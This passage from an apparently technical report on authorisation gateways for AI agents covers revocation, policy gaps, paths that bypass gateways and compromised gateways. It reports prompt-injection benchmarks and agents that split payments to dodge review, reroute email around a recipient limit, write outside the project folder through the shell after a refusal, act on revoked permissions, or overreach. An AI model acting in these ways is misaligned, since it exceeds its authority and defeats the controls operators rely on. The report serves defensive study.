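The sink can check an approval and apply the effect in one step only if it controls both records. When another service holds the approvals, CommitGate uses a reservation, a single-use permit that covers one exact effect and expires after a short time *τ*. The sink uses up the permit as it applies the effect. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar permit.

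A reservation remains valid even if someone revokes the approval behind it. If the reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the sink may still act up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issued the permit. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds. A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately must use permits it can cancel, or make the two services commit together.

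Larger companies may have many gateways, each with its own copy of the permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested eight gateways that got their updates from two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but a deliberate fault stopped one from passing it on to its four gateways. In every trial, 112 of 225 calls still ran. That share depends entirely on how many calls the experiment assigned to those four gateways, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

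In another test, a live agent kept working after the revocation. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 31 of its later calls. With the fault, it made 344 calls and 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a record of sending, receiving and storing a revocation cannot establish that it worked, because the record would look the same if one gateway had failed to enforce it. An administrator who revokes Dana's access therefore needs confirmation from every gateway, and evidence from the payment service that no later payment went through.

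An agent may already have passed some of its authority beyond the gateways. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job and reserved a resource with an outside provider. Its operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but the queued job can still run. The paper proposes a barrier at each service that can still cause an effect. In its tests, a scheduled job went through after cancellation alone, but not with the barrier in place.

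When a task is cancelled, Zhu and Wang let a shared worker continue only if it can show permission that does not depend on the revoked one. Deleting everything connected with the task could stop work that the worker is doing for someone else with valid authority.

Pausing an agent for approval does not reliably stop its other actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in five of six agent frameworks, while one action awaited approval, another running alongside it could still finish. Old permissions can also persist in an agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that none of five memory systems reliably withheld revoked facts, and that agents acted on those facts even when instructed not to.

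### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that every effect the sink applies has a valid justification when it is applied, regardless of earlier revocations and updates. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the sink and that the final check and the effect happen as a single step. It also makes two assumptions about the evidence.

The issuers must be honest and careful. They must give each justification its own identifier and name the version that was current when someone gave the approval. If a faulty service paired approval 3 with version 8 under a single identifier, the pairing would pass every check, including Coherent. Signatures would not help, because the service would sign the faulty pairing itself. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the two prototypes for separate services do not fully meet this condition. In one, the justification names the version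 the agent saw, and the tests were set up so that this matched the approved version.

The policy must also list every fact that an approval depends on. In 14 of the 17 advisories, the fix checks the grant or whether the action matches the approval. Commit-time authorisation always requires both checks. In the other three, the fix checks a premise: the script's contents, the program a command name resolves to, or the directory a link points to. A company that had not listed the script's contents would have run the rewritten script with a formally valid justification.

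The proofs also leave out crashes, changes of policy, and whether the Python services behave like the model.

### Refusing legitimate work

A gateway that requires current evidence must refuse requests when that evidence arrives late. In Shaw's tests of Oathpost, a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between the decision service and its database stopped most work. A role set to fail closed sent 1,415 requests during the delay, and 1,242 of them (88%) received no decision. So many failed because each decision holds a lock on the company's log during several exchanges with the database. Other requests wait for the lock, and the service refuses any that wait more than two seconds. Service recovered within about a second of the delay ending.

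Such a refusal usually delays a supplier's invoice by a few minutes, but it can do much more harm if the agent is trying to shut down a failing machine.

Short reservations cause a similar loss. When sixteen workers shared one client program, the typical permit waited 342 milliseconds before use, so almost every permit with a 100-millisecond life expired. Giving each worker its own program cut the wait to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of the operations then succeeded. A longer life also helps, but it extends the period in which a revoked approval still works. A longer life does not help when all sixteen workers try to change the same record, because the first change creates a new version and the other fifteen permits refer to the old one. Only 6.25% of the attempts then succeed.

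Premises that are too broad also block harmless work. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had never read caused 16 refusals across the five models. In another set of tests, the sink refused all nine harmless cases when counters covered a whole service. When counters covered only the facts behind each effect, it allowed all nine and still stopped every invalid case.

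Somebody has to decide which facts each approval depends on. If Dana's company tied each approval to the supplier's entire record, a corrected phone number would delay the payment. If it tied the approval only to the amount and the account number, the two o'clock payment would still go to the thief.

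## Policies that permit what nobody intended

Even when the caller is honest, the facts are accurate and the approval is current, the gateway will allow a harmful payment if the policy permits it. The cause may be a rule that is too broad, a missing rule, or a harmful sequence of calls that the rules permit individually. The policy at Dana's company has all three weaknesses. Its two rules require a verified account for every payment and a reviewer for payments above 2,000 euros.

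| Fault | What the two rules allow | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | Paying invoice 4417 into a different supplier's verified account | A rule that the payee must match the supplier on the invoice |
| Missing rule | Paying invoice 4417 twice | A rule against paying an invoice that the company has already paid |
| Harmful sequence | Paying a 5,400-euro invoice as three payments of 1,800 euros | A limit on the total paid to one supplier over a period |

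An overly broad rule is easier to find than a missing one. Someone reading the rule about verified accounts can ask whether it allows too many accounts, but nothing in the policy would remind them that it lacks a rule about duplicate payments.

### Rules that are too broad

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that accepts payments to anyone in the user's transaction history. In tests with injected instructions, the gate refused all 183 calls that served the attacker directly, usually because the recipient was unknown. But it allowed payments that an injection had diverted to a payee already in the history. A dishonest supplier could profit from the same weakness at Dana's company. *NOMOS* suggests tying each payment to a specific request for it, but does not test this.

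Exceptions can also make a policy too broad. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, but exempts managers on the corporate network from the invoice requirement. The natural way to write this exception is a separate rule permitting payments from the corporate network. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, a request succeeds if at least one permission applies and no prohibition does. The separate rule therefore lets a manager on the network issue payments at midnight, although the exception was meant to waive only the invoice approval.

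Several policies together can also permit what nobody intended. *AESP* (2026), a payment system for agents, lets a user keep several policies active and approves a payment if any of them permits it. An emergency policy with a limit of 10,000 euros would override an everyday limit of 2,000 euros while it was active. *AESP* relies on the user not to issue overly broad policies, but it requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions.

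### One payment split into three

An agent may split a payment even when no attacker is involved. If it is trying to pay a 5,400-euro invoice and finds that the full amount needs review, it might discover that three payments of 1,800 euros go straight through. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. Checking individual purchases more accurately would not help, because only the total violates the policy.

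The remedy is a cumulative limit. Let *a* be the proposed payment, *S* the amount the company has paid or set aside for the same supplier over the past 30 days, and *L* the limit. The gateway allows the payment without review only if

*a* ≤ 2,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ *L*

If *L* is 4,000 euros, the first two payments of 1,800 euros go through, and the third goes to a reviewer because it would bring the total to 5,400. The limit reduces the possible loss, but 3,600 euros has already left the bank. Setting *L* at 2,000 euros would catch the second payment, but it would also send an honest supplier's second invoice of the month to review.

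If the agent makes all three calls at once, each check may find that *S* is still zero and allow the payment. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), with limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, the system reserves part of the monthly limit before each payment runs, so later checks count the reserved amount.

The company must also decide whose payments to add together. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts can make a total wrong. If one fraudster controls five supplier records, a limit of 4,000 euros per supplier lets them collect 20,000 euros. A limit on the agent's total spending would cover all five records, but it would have to be high enough to pay all legitimate invoices, so a few fraudulent payments could still fit under it.

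The running total is itself a fact that the gateway has to trust. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, note that Cedar is stateless by design, so it keeps no record of earlier calls. Another component has to keep the total and supply it with each request. If that component fails to count a payment or resets the total too early, the rule will allow too much.

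Some harmful sequences need a different remedy. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer's policy sends any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the customer passes the check. A later document brings the total to $285,000, but the system issues a quote automatically without repeating the check. The remedy is to check the final total.

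In a third example, an insurer's rule sends an application to a senior reviewer if it has at least three significant problems. The system finds four. One step then corrects an address, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third classifies a discrepancy as minor, which leaves one problem and no senior review. Each step was within its authority, and none would have prevented the review on its own. The insurer can recount the problems if it kept the original documents, but it must still trust whoever decides which discrepancies are minor. All of these examples are invented, so they don't show how common such sequences are.

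### Why a verified engine cannot find a missing rule

A policy engine is the part of a gateway that applies the rules. Its developers may prove that it applies them correctly, but this does not show that the rules are right. Let sem(*P*) be the set of requests that policy *P* permits, and let *I* be the set that the company means to permit. A correct engine allows a request exactly when it belongs to sem(*P*). The unintended permissions are the requests in

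sem(*P*) \ *I*

which means everything in sem(*P*) that is not in *I*. The engine cannot work out this difference because nobody has given it *I*. For example, the loosest policy in *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agent payments, permits payments of up to $50,000 to any recipient. The benchmark therefore counts a transfer to anyone as correct behaviour under that policy.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in permissions with ordinary software bugs. A program that writes outside its area of memory may crash, and a testing tool can detect the error without a description of what the program is for. But letting one user read another's records is an error only if somebody meant to forbid it. Automated testing therefore finds many memory errors but easily misses errors in permissions.

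A stateless engine cannot allow an invoice's first payment and refuse a duplicate if each request contains only the payee, the account's status, the amount and any approval. The first and second payments of invoice 4417 would look identical, so the engine would have to give both the same answer. The company has to add a new fact to the request, such as whether it has already paid the invoice, before anyone can write a rule that refuses only the duplicate.

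### What policy analysis can check

Policy analysis examines the rules before any agent makes a request. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, published in 2025 by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a tool that looks for four kinds of problem within a policy. The tool translates the policy into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then check the policy against every possible request, whereas an ordinary test covers only the requests that somebody thought to try.

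| Problem | Example in a payment policy |
|---|---|
| A permission that adds nothing | One rule permits payments up to 500 euros, but another already permits them up to 2,000 |
| A condition that nothing can meet | A rule applies only to payments that are both below 500 euros and above 2,000 |
| A permission that a prohibition cancels | One rule permits urgent payments to unverified accounts, but another forbids all payments to them |
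| An action that the policy always refuses | No request to issue a refund can succeed |

These checks find rules that have no effect and actions that can never happen, but none directly detects permissions that are too broad. To find those, an analyst needs something to compare the policy with.

One option is to compare the new policy with its previous version. The tool reports whether the new version permits the same requests, more, fewer, or some that the old one denied while denying others it permitted. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing service into three simpler rules that seem equivalent. The comparison shows that the new version is stricter, because its ban on opening private photos also applies to their owners. A similar comparison would show that an exception for the corporate network had allowed payments at midnight. But it won't flag duplicate payments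 if both versions allow them.

Analysts can also compare a policy with written limits. Vatsa and colleagues use floors, which are sets of requests that the policy must permit, and ceilings, which are sets that it must stay within. For a floor *F* and a ceiling *C* that cover the same kind of request, the policy must satisfy

*F* ⊆ sem(*P*) ⊆ *C*

At Dana's company, the floor might include paying an approved invoice into the supplier's verified account, and the ceiling might exclude payments to any other account. If a policy permits more than the ceiling allows, the solver can produce an example of a request that the policy should have refused. But people write the ceiling, and they can forget to exclude duplicate payments there too. A data owner can make the same kind of mistake when setting the ceiling in OBPE.

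A policy can also permit too much because its vocabulary is too coarse. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, a policy is meant to let members of a band download that band's new album. If the system records only that a user is a "band member", a member of any band can download it. No later check can detect this, because the system doesn't record which band a user belongs to. Someone has to notice the problem when choosing which facts to record.

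Analysing one request at a time also misses payments split across several requests. Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues, has analysers that explore sequences of calls, but only up to a fixed length.

Rego is another widely used policy language. *RegoMender* (2026) collected fixes to faulty Rego policies from 2,847 public code repositories. It reports that no public dataset for testing automatic repairs existed before, and that developers still mostly debug them by hand or with improvised help from a language model.

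### Policies written by language models

A company might ask a language model to turn its written requirements into a policy. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 375 requirements, checking each policy against floors, ceilings and similar conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.87% of cases but met every condition in only 33.60%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and met every condition in 30.67%. That a policy is well formed is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

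The models were usually partly right. GPT-6 Astra's policies met about 71% of the conditions on average, and some failures made a policy too strict rather than too loose. Each model had only one attempt. When Zhou and colleagues showed a small trained model which conditions it had failed, its success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. Telling it only that it had failed raised the rate by about two percentage points.

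The conditions in these tests came from an automated process, and Zhou and colleagues reviewed only a sample of them. Some apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous requirement.

In AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, a person or a model first approves a small condition for each requirement. The system derives the floors and ceilings from these conditions, and a model then writes a policy to fit them. AutoCedar was tested on 200 cases, each with a separately prepared correct policy. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 of them, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

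Of the remaining errors, three were cases that AutoCedar failed to finish. In another 19, the policy passed all of AutoCedar's own checks but differed from the correct policy. In 17 of those 19, a floor (a set of requests the policy must permit) included requests that the correct policy refuses, so the model could pass the checks only by adding an unintended permission.

Models can also write policies with too coarse a vocabulary. On a set of healthcare requirements, a directly written policy could represent 189 of 208 test requests but decided only 51 of them correctly. AutoCedar's policy could represent 181 and decided 179 correctly. The direct policy used general categories of records and actions, which let it represent more requests but lost distinctions that the requirements depended on.

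### Blocking one dangerous tool

The simplest policy is a static allow-list, a fixed list of the tools an agent may use in any circumstances. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested one with agents that help run computer networks. These agents read incident tickets, logs and chat messages, and can call six simulated tools. The allow-list permitted every tool except the most dangerous one, which changes the network's configuration.

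The benchmark has 80 attack scenarios in which the text the agent reads contains a malicious instruction or a false claim of approval. Three models faced each scenario, which gave 240 runs. Shayoni and colleagues measured the unsafe tool-action rate (UTAR):

UTAR = (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of completed runs, and *U*ᵢ is 1 if the action finally executed in run *i* was unsafe and 0 otherwise. An unsafe proposal that the defence blocked does not count. Another ten scenarios, or 30 runs, contained a legitimate configuration change with a genuine approval.

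| Defence | UTAR in attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions to the model | 25.63% | 30 of 30 |
| Second check by the same model | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Static allow-list | 5.00% | 0 of 30 |
| Gate that checks approval records | 0.00% | 30 of 30 |

The allow-list's overall UTAR of 5% depends on the mix of attacks tested. The list stopped every unauthorised configuration change but none of the 12 attempts to obtain sensitive information, because the agent could still use the tool that shows the network's internal layout. Its UTAR was 100% for those 12 attacks and 0% for the rest. If half of the attacks had sought the network layout, with the same results, the overall figure would have been 50%. At Dana's company, blocking the payment tool would likewise not stop an agent from reading suppliers' bank details.

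The allow-list also refused all 30 approved changes, since it could not distinguish them from attacks. The gate allowed a change only if the tool, device, change and time matched a genuine approval record, and it also checked sensitive reads. It therefore blocked more attacks and allowed more legitimate work than the allow-list.

These results depend on the approval records being accurate and on the attackers being unable to alter them. The scenarios were also synthetic, the three models were small, and each run involved only one tool call. With no unsafe actions in 240 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's UTAR reaches 1.58%. That interval accounts for the limited number of runs but not for the chance that someone corrupts the records.

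### Rules written by users

People who use agents at home have no security department to write their policies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether they could write useful rules themselves. In August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in online sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

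One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

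| Result | Approve every action | Automatic handling | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic handling did, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The time they saved compared with approving every action was not reliable either.

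The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 cases of overreach that those rules sent to them. "Allow" rules let through only another 15. Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without affecting any necessary work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They could not have known this in advance, and in the other categories their "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

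The study doesn't show that writing rules makes people more careless. The three groups differed in several ways, and people in the third group saw only the actions their own rules had referred to them. Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Nobody risked real money or data, and people had little chance to write precise rules with four broad categories.

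A real system would also have to categorise each tool correctly. Yan built a classifier for this but did not use it in the study. In a separate simulation of "never" rules, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those that should have been allowed.

### Strict rules, loose rules and exceptions

Strict policies can stop useful work, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may respond to an overly strict policy by switching off the protection entirely. They used language models to turn a hospital policy of 88 rules into Cedar, then applied the result to recorded runs of a medical agent. In one set of ordinary tasks, the policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that blocked most often sensibly required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. The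 study measured how much of the policy the system enforced, but did not test whether an agent could still do its job under it.

Spending limits raise the same problem. In *APEX* (2026), a test of controls on agent payments, a budget policy reduced total spending from $550 to $400. But in the runs that represented normal use, the budget ran out after ten requests, and the system refused the other half of the requests. The reduction therefore includes payments the user may have wanted.

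A company should start with a strict policy for irreversible actions, even though a loose one would avoid these refusals, because a supplier can wait a day for a legitimate payment but the company may never recover a fraudulent one. Strictness also causes less disruption when the gateway has better information. For example, a rule that compares the payee with the supplier on an approved order can stop diverted payments without sending every payment to a reviewer. The company must then keep its orders accurate and prevent the agent from changing them.

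AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends trying out a new policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. This works well for finding legitimate calls that the policy would block, but it is much less useful for finding bad calls that the policy would permit, because a few weeks of normal work may not include a split payment or a duplicate invoice. The company has to invent those cases and test them.

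Once a policy is in force, people will ask for exceptions. If a supplier urgently needs 2,400 euros and the reviewer is away, someone may raise the review threshold to 2,500 euros for everyone. An exception for that one invoice, with an expiry date, would solve the same problem and permit much less. AWS recommends removing unused permissions every quarter, but that would not remove a higher threshold that the agent uses every day.

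## Calls that never reach the gateway

A gateway can check a payment only if the payment passes through it, which depends on how the company has set up its systems. Suppose Dana's company first connected the accounts agent directly to the bank, using a key stored on the agent's machine, then added the gateway a few months later without removing the key. The agent now receives a forged invoice for 1,800 euros, payable to an unverified account. The gateway denies the call, but the agent sends the same payment straight to the bank with the old key, and the bank accepts it because the key is still valid. The gateway's log shows only the denial, so anyone who reads only the log will think the payment was stopped.

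Calls can bypass the gateway without an attacker if an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to its task. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes an assistant whose mass email failed because it exceeded a limit on recipients. The assistant offered to send it from the employee's personal mailbox instead, and the employee agreed without noticing that this avoided the limit.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, define complete mediation in terms of effects. Two actions *a* and *a*′ are equivalent if

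Effects(*a*) = Effects(*a*′)

and a check on a protected effect must cover every equivalent action. If one reachable path avoids the check, the guarantee fails for that effect, however well the check works elsewhere. At Dana's company, a payment might leave through the payment tool, the bank's programming interface, a browser signed in to the bank's website, or another agent with payment rights. A rule on the payment tool covers only the first.

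### Built-in tools

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that many of their checks each covered only one tool. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. But in that mode, a shell command could write outside the folder in all three products. When a live model ran Gemini CLI, it used the shell to write outside the folder in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused.

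Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but shell commands in both products, and in Codex CLI, could reach an internal machine. With the same live model, Codex CLI's agent reached that machine in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's reached it in one, and Claude Code's never tried.

Stricter settings help. By default, Codex CLI uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code asks for approval. But in all 45 runs, helper agents inherited their parent's access, so a helper could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

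### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which passes the model's tool calls to the tools. The framework may not check each call against a policy first. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audits the public code of three products and finds that none has a default check that examines a call's actual values and fails closed.

| Product | Check on the tool | Treatment of arguments | Default policy check before the tool runs |
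|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Looks up the name among the available tools | Usually checks their shape | None; developers can add human approval |
| LlamaIndex | Confirms that a tool with that name exists | Describes their expected shape | None; a tool's author can add human approval |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Fixed list of allowed actions, plus the limits of the Stripe key | Passes on the model's amount, customer and other values | None in the public code |

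A shape check might confirm that an amount is a number and an account is text, but an attacker's account number would also pass.

A demonstration used a fixed tool call to try to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's normal path made the change in a mock payment system, and LlamaIndex had the same gap. ScopeGate, a policy check built for the study, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list.

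A companion benchmark measured how often models attempted such a call when planted text presented an unauthorised action as part of the task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. All the scenarios came from one researcher. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may make further checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its calls outside the task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells controls for agents, but their LangGraph finding agrees with the separate audit.

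The OpenClaw framework has layered tool policies and restrictions for each agent, while the LangChain framework leaves authorisation to the application or to add-on code. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) warns that a framework that supports restrictions or approvals does not necessarily enforce them automatically. A developer still has to configure them and connect them to every tool.

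### Where to put the check

According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a policy check gives the same protection wherever it runs, as long as every call with an effect passes through it and the model cannot influence the policy. Some locations make it much easier to ensure that every such call passes through the check.

| Where the check runs | What it covers | How a call can avoid it |
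|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Calls that the agent's software submits to it | Code running in that process skips or changes the check |
| At a network gateway | Requests that the network sends through it | The agent uses another route or acts on its own machine |
| At the boundary of an isolated environment | File changes and network requests that leave the environment | The agent finds an uncovered channel or escapes |
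| At the service | Every request to that service | The caller uses another identity that the service accepts |

A check inside the agent's process is the easiest to install, and it receives the tool's name and arguments directly. But *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) points out that such a check has the same privileges as the agent's own code. That code can skip the check, replace it or alter its answer without exploiting any flaw. The danger is greatest when the agent can run programs. If the model can only return text, and the surrounding software checks every call it finds in that text, the model has no direct way to interfere with the check.

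A gateway on a separate machine is harder to alter, but the company still has to force traffic through it. *aiAuthZ* recommends making the gateway the network's only exit and keeping all credentials on it. Keeping the credentials there would have made a direct call from Dana's agent useless, because the agent would have had no key to send.

Neither measure covers an agent that runs inside another company's product. According to The Hacker News, agents inside Salesforce, Slack and Microsoft 365 can read and change records without sending anything through the customer's gateway. The customer then depends on the permissions and controls the product offers.

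### Making the service refuse other callers

The Sovereign Execution Broker, a design by He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, relies on the service to reject calls that go around it. The broker is a gateway for changes to cloud systems, such as opening a port in a firewall. A change happens in four steps:

1. A separate approval system examines the agent's proposal and signs a certificate for that change.
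2. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate is current and unused. It also checks whether the affected system has changed since the approval.
3. The broker obtains a short-lived credential limited to the change and uses it to call the service.
4. The broker signs a record of the result.

The agent never holds a credential that can make changes. On Amazon's cloud, an organisation-wide rule denies high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or uses a session the broker created. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, only the broker's account may change protected resources.

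Let *M* be the set of identities from which a service accepts changes, *B* the broker's identity and the sessions it creates, *E* the emergency accounts that staff use during an outage, and *A* the identities that an agent can use directly. The deployment must satisfy

*M* ⊆ *B* ∪ *E* and *A* ∩ *M* = ∅

In other words, the service accepts changes only from the broker and the emergency accounts, and the agent can use neither. At Dana's company, the old key belongs to both *A* and *M*, so the second condition fails.

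He and Yu also assume that the cloud provider enforces its access rules correctly, and that the broker, its signing keys, its log and the revocation service are sound. The provider's rules cannot always express a detailed limit, so a rule may restrict a credential to one firewall but not to one port. The broker must then send the request through a proxy that reads its contents. If nothing can enforce the limit, the broker refuses the change.

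| Median time | Kubernetes change | Amazon firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Estimated total | 40.7 ms | 221.9 ms |

Most of the added time is spent checking the system's current state and obtaining the credential. These delays hardly matter for a firewall change or a supplier payment. A broker outage matters more because it stops agents from making any changes. Amazon's temporary credentials also last at least 15 minutes, so a leaked one can be used within its limits until it expires.

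He and Yu injected nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and no unauthorised change went through. But these tests covered the broker's own checks, using altered requests, reused certificates and similar faults. None included a direct call with a leftover credential, which the design rules out by assumption. The results therefore don't show that a particular company has removed every leftover credential.

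To copy this arrangement, Dana's company would need the bank to accept payments only from the gateway's identity. If the bank doesn't offer that setting, the company has to find and cancel the other keys itself.

### Holding effects at the boundary

A rule at the bank does not stop the agent from sending invoices to an outside website. Kairos covers many destinations at once by enclosing the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine. The agent can affect the outside world only through its working folder, a network proxy, and the terminal that carries the user's task and the agent's answers. A script the agent writes produces the same kinds of file changes and network requests as a built-in tool, so the agent cannot avoid the check by using the shell.

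Kairos releases an effect, refuses it or holds it for a later decision. Held file changes go into a temporary layer, much as in Tether. Held network requests wait at the proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A second model or a person then compares the held effects with the user's task and decides whether to release them. If the agent needs the real reply, such as when it fetches a web page, the decision must come before the request goes out.

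The guarantee that nothing leaves without release holds only if the covered channels are the only ones, the agent cannot escape from the virtual machine, and the host computer and the monitor work correctly. The company must also trust the model's provider, because Kairos logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through. *Kairos* cites a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated agents broke into another company's systems.

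Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. The second model increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On more open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, the agent completed 37.1% under attack, compared with a previously published 55.5% without a defence. Completion was lower because later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was holding.

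AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so no file change or request crossed a real boundary in these tests. An adapter converted each tool call into an event for Kairos to judge. The attack figures therefore measure how well Kairos decides what to release, while the claim that nothing can bypass it depends on the design and its assumptions.

A boundary also receives less meaningful information than a tool gateway. A payment tool gives the gateway the payee and amount as named arguments, whereas the boundary receives a web request to the bank and must interpret it. *Kairos* treats the two kinds of check as complementary. Dana's company could isolate the agent so that it can reach other systems only through the gateway, which would apply the payment rules. If the bank also accepted only the gateway's identity, a gap in the isolation would not be enough for the agent to make a payment.

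### Testing for another path

An operator can check for other paths in four ways:

1. List every identity from which the bank accepts payments, and cancel all except the gateway's and any emergency accounts.
2. From the agent's own environment, try a harmless test payment by every known route that avoids the gateway. Each attempt should fail, while the same payment through the gateway should succeed. Without that comparison, the attempts might have failed only because the test service was down.
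3. Stop the gateway and try again. No payment should go through.
4. Regularly compare the bank's list of payments with the gateway's log. A payment with no matching entry took another path.

A script should make the test payments, because a live model may not attempt them, as happened with Claude Code. Li and colleagues counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, and they judged the outcome from the state of the system rather than the tool's reply. The operator should also deliberately open a bypass in a test copy to check that the test detects it. When Zheng and Yang included such a path in their experiments, the harmful effect went through even though every check on the normal path still worked.

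These tests cover only the paths that somebody has listed. Son wrote an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the most privileged part, and at first reported that the kernel checked all 123 paths from agents to the system. A later recount found 59 paths. The kernel checked 43 of them, ten did nothing that needed a check, and six let agents reach stored data or messages unchecked. Son withdrew the original claim and notes that even the new count leaves out flaws in the kernel and tampering with the hardware. Son had the system's entire source code, whereas most companies run agents and tools that other people wrote.

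A new tool, a software update or a new key can also open a path around the gateway the day after a successful test. The comparison with the bank's records can reveal a payment made through a path that nobody listed, but only after the money has left. If the agent sends invoices to an outsider through such a path, the company may have no similar record to check.

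## When the gateway itself is compromised

Once Dana's company has cancelled the leftover bank key, only the gateway can pay suppliers, which makes it a much more valuable target. An attacker who controls the gateway can skip the policy and send a payment straight to the bank, without forging an invoice or stealing Dana's login. The bank will accept the payment because it comes from the identity the bank trusts.

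A gateway usually holds five things that an attacker would want.

| Held by the gateway | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Tool credentials | Call the bank directly, even after the company has cleaned the gateway, until someone cancels the credentials |
| Signing keys | Issue permissions or log entries that other systems accept as genuine |
| Policy | Read it to learn which payments avoid review, or change it so that the gateway allows the theft |
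| Pending approvals | Mark a 2,400-euro payment as approved, or change its payee after the reviewer has answered |
| Logs | Learn whom the company pays, and delete or rewrite evidence |

An attacker who can only read the gateway's storage still gets the credentials and keys, unless the company keeps them in separate hardware. An attacker who can run programs on the gateway can usually do everything in the table.

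Logs can also leak credentials by accident. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to language models from many providers and can connect agents to MCP tools. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy users' keys, unencrypted, into its spending logs and monitoring systems. Anyone allowed to read those records could have used the keys.

### Why central control concentrates risk

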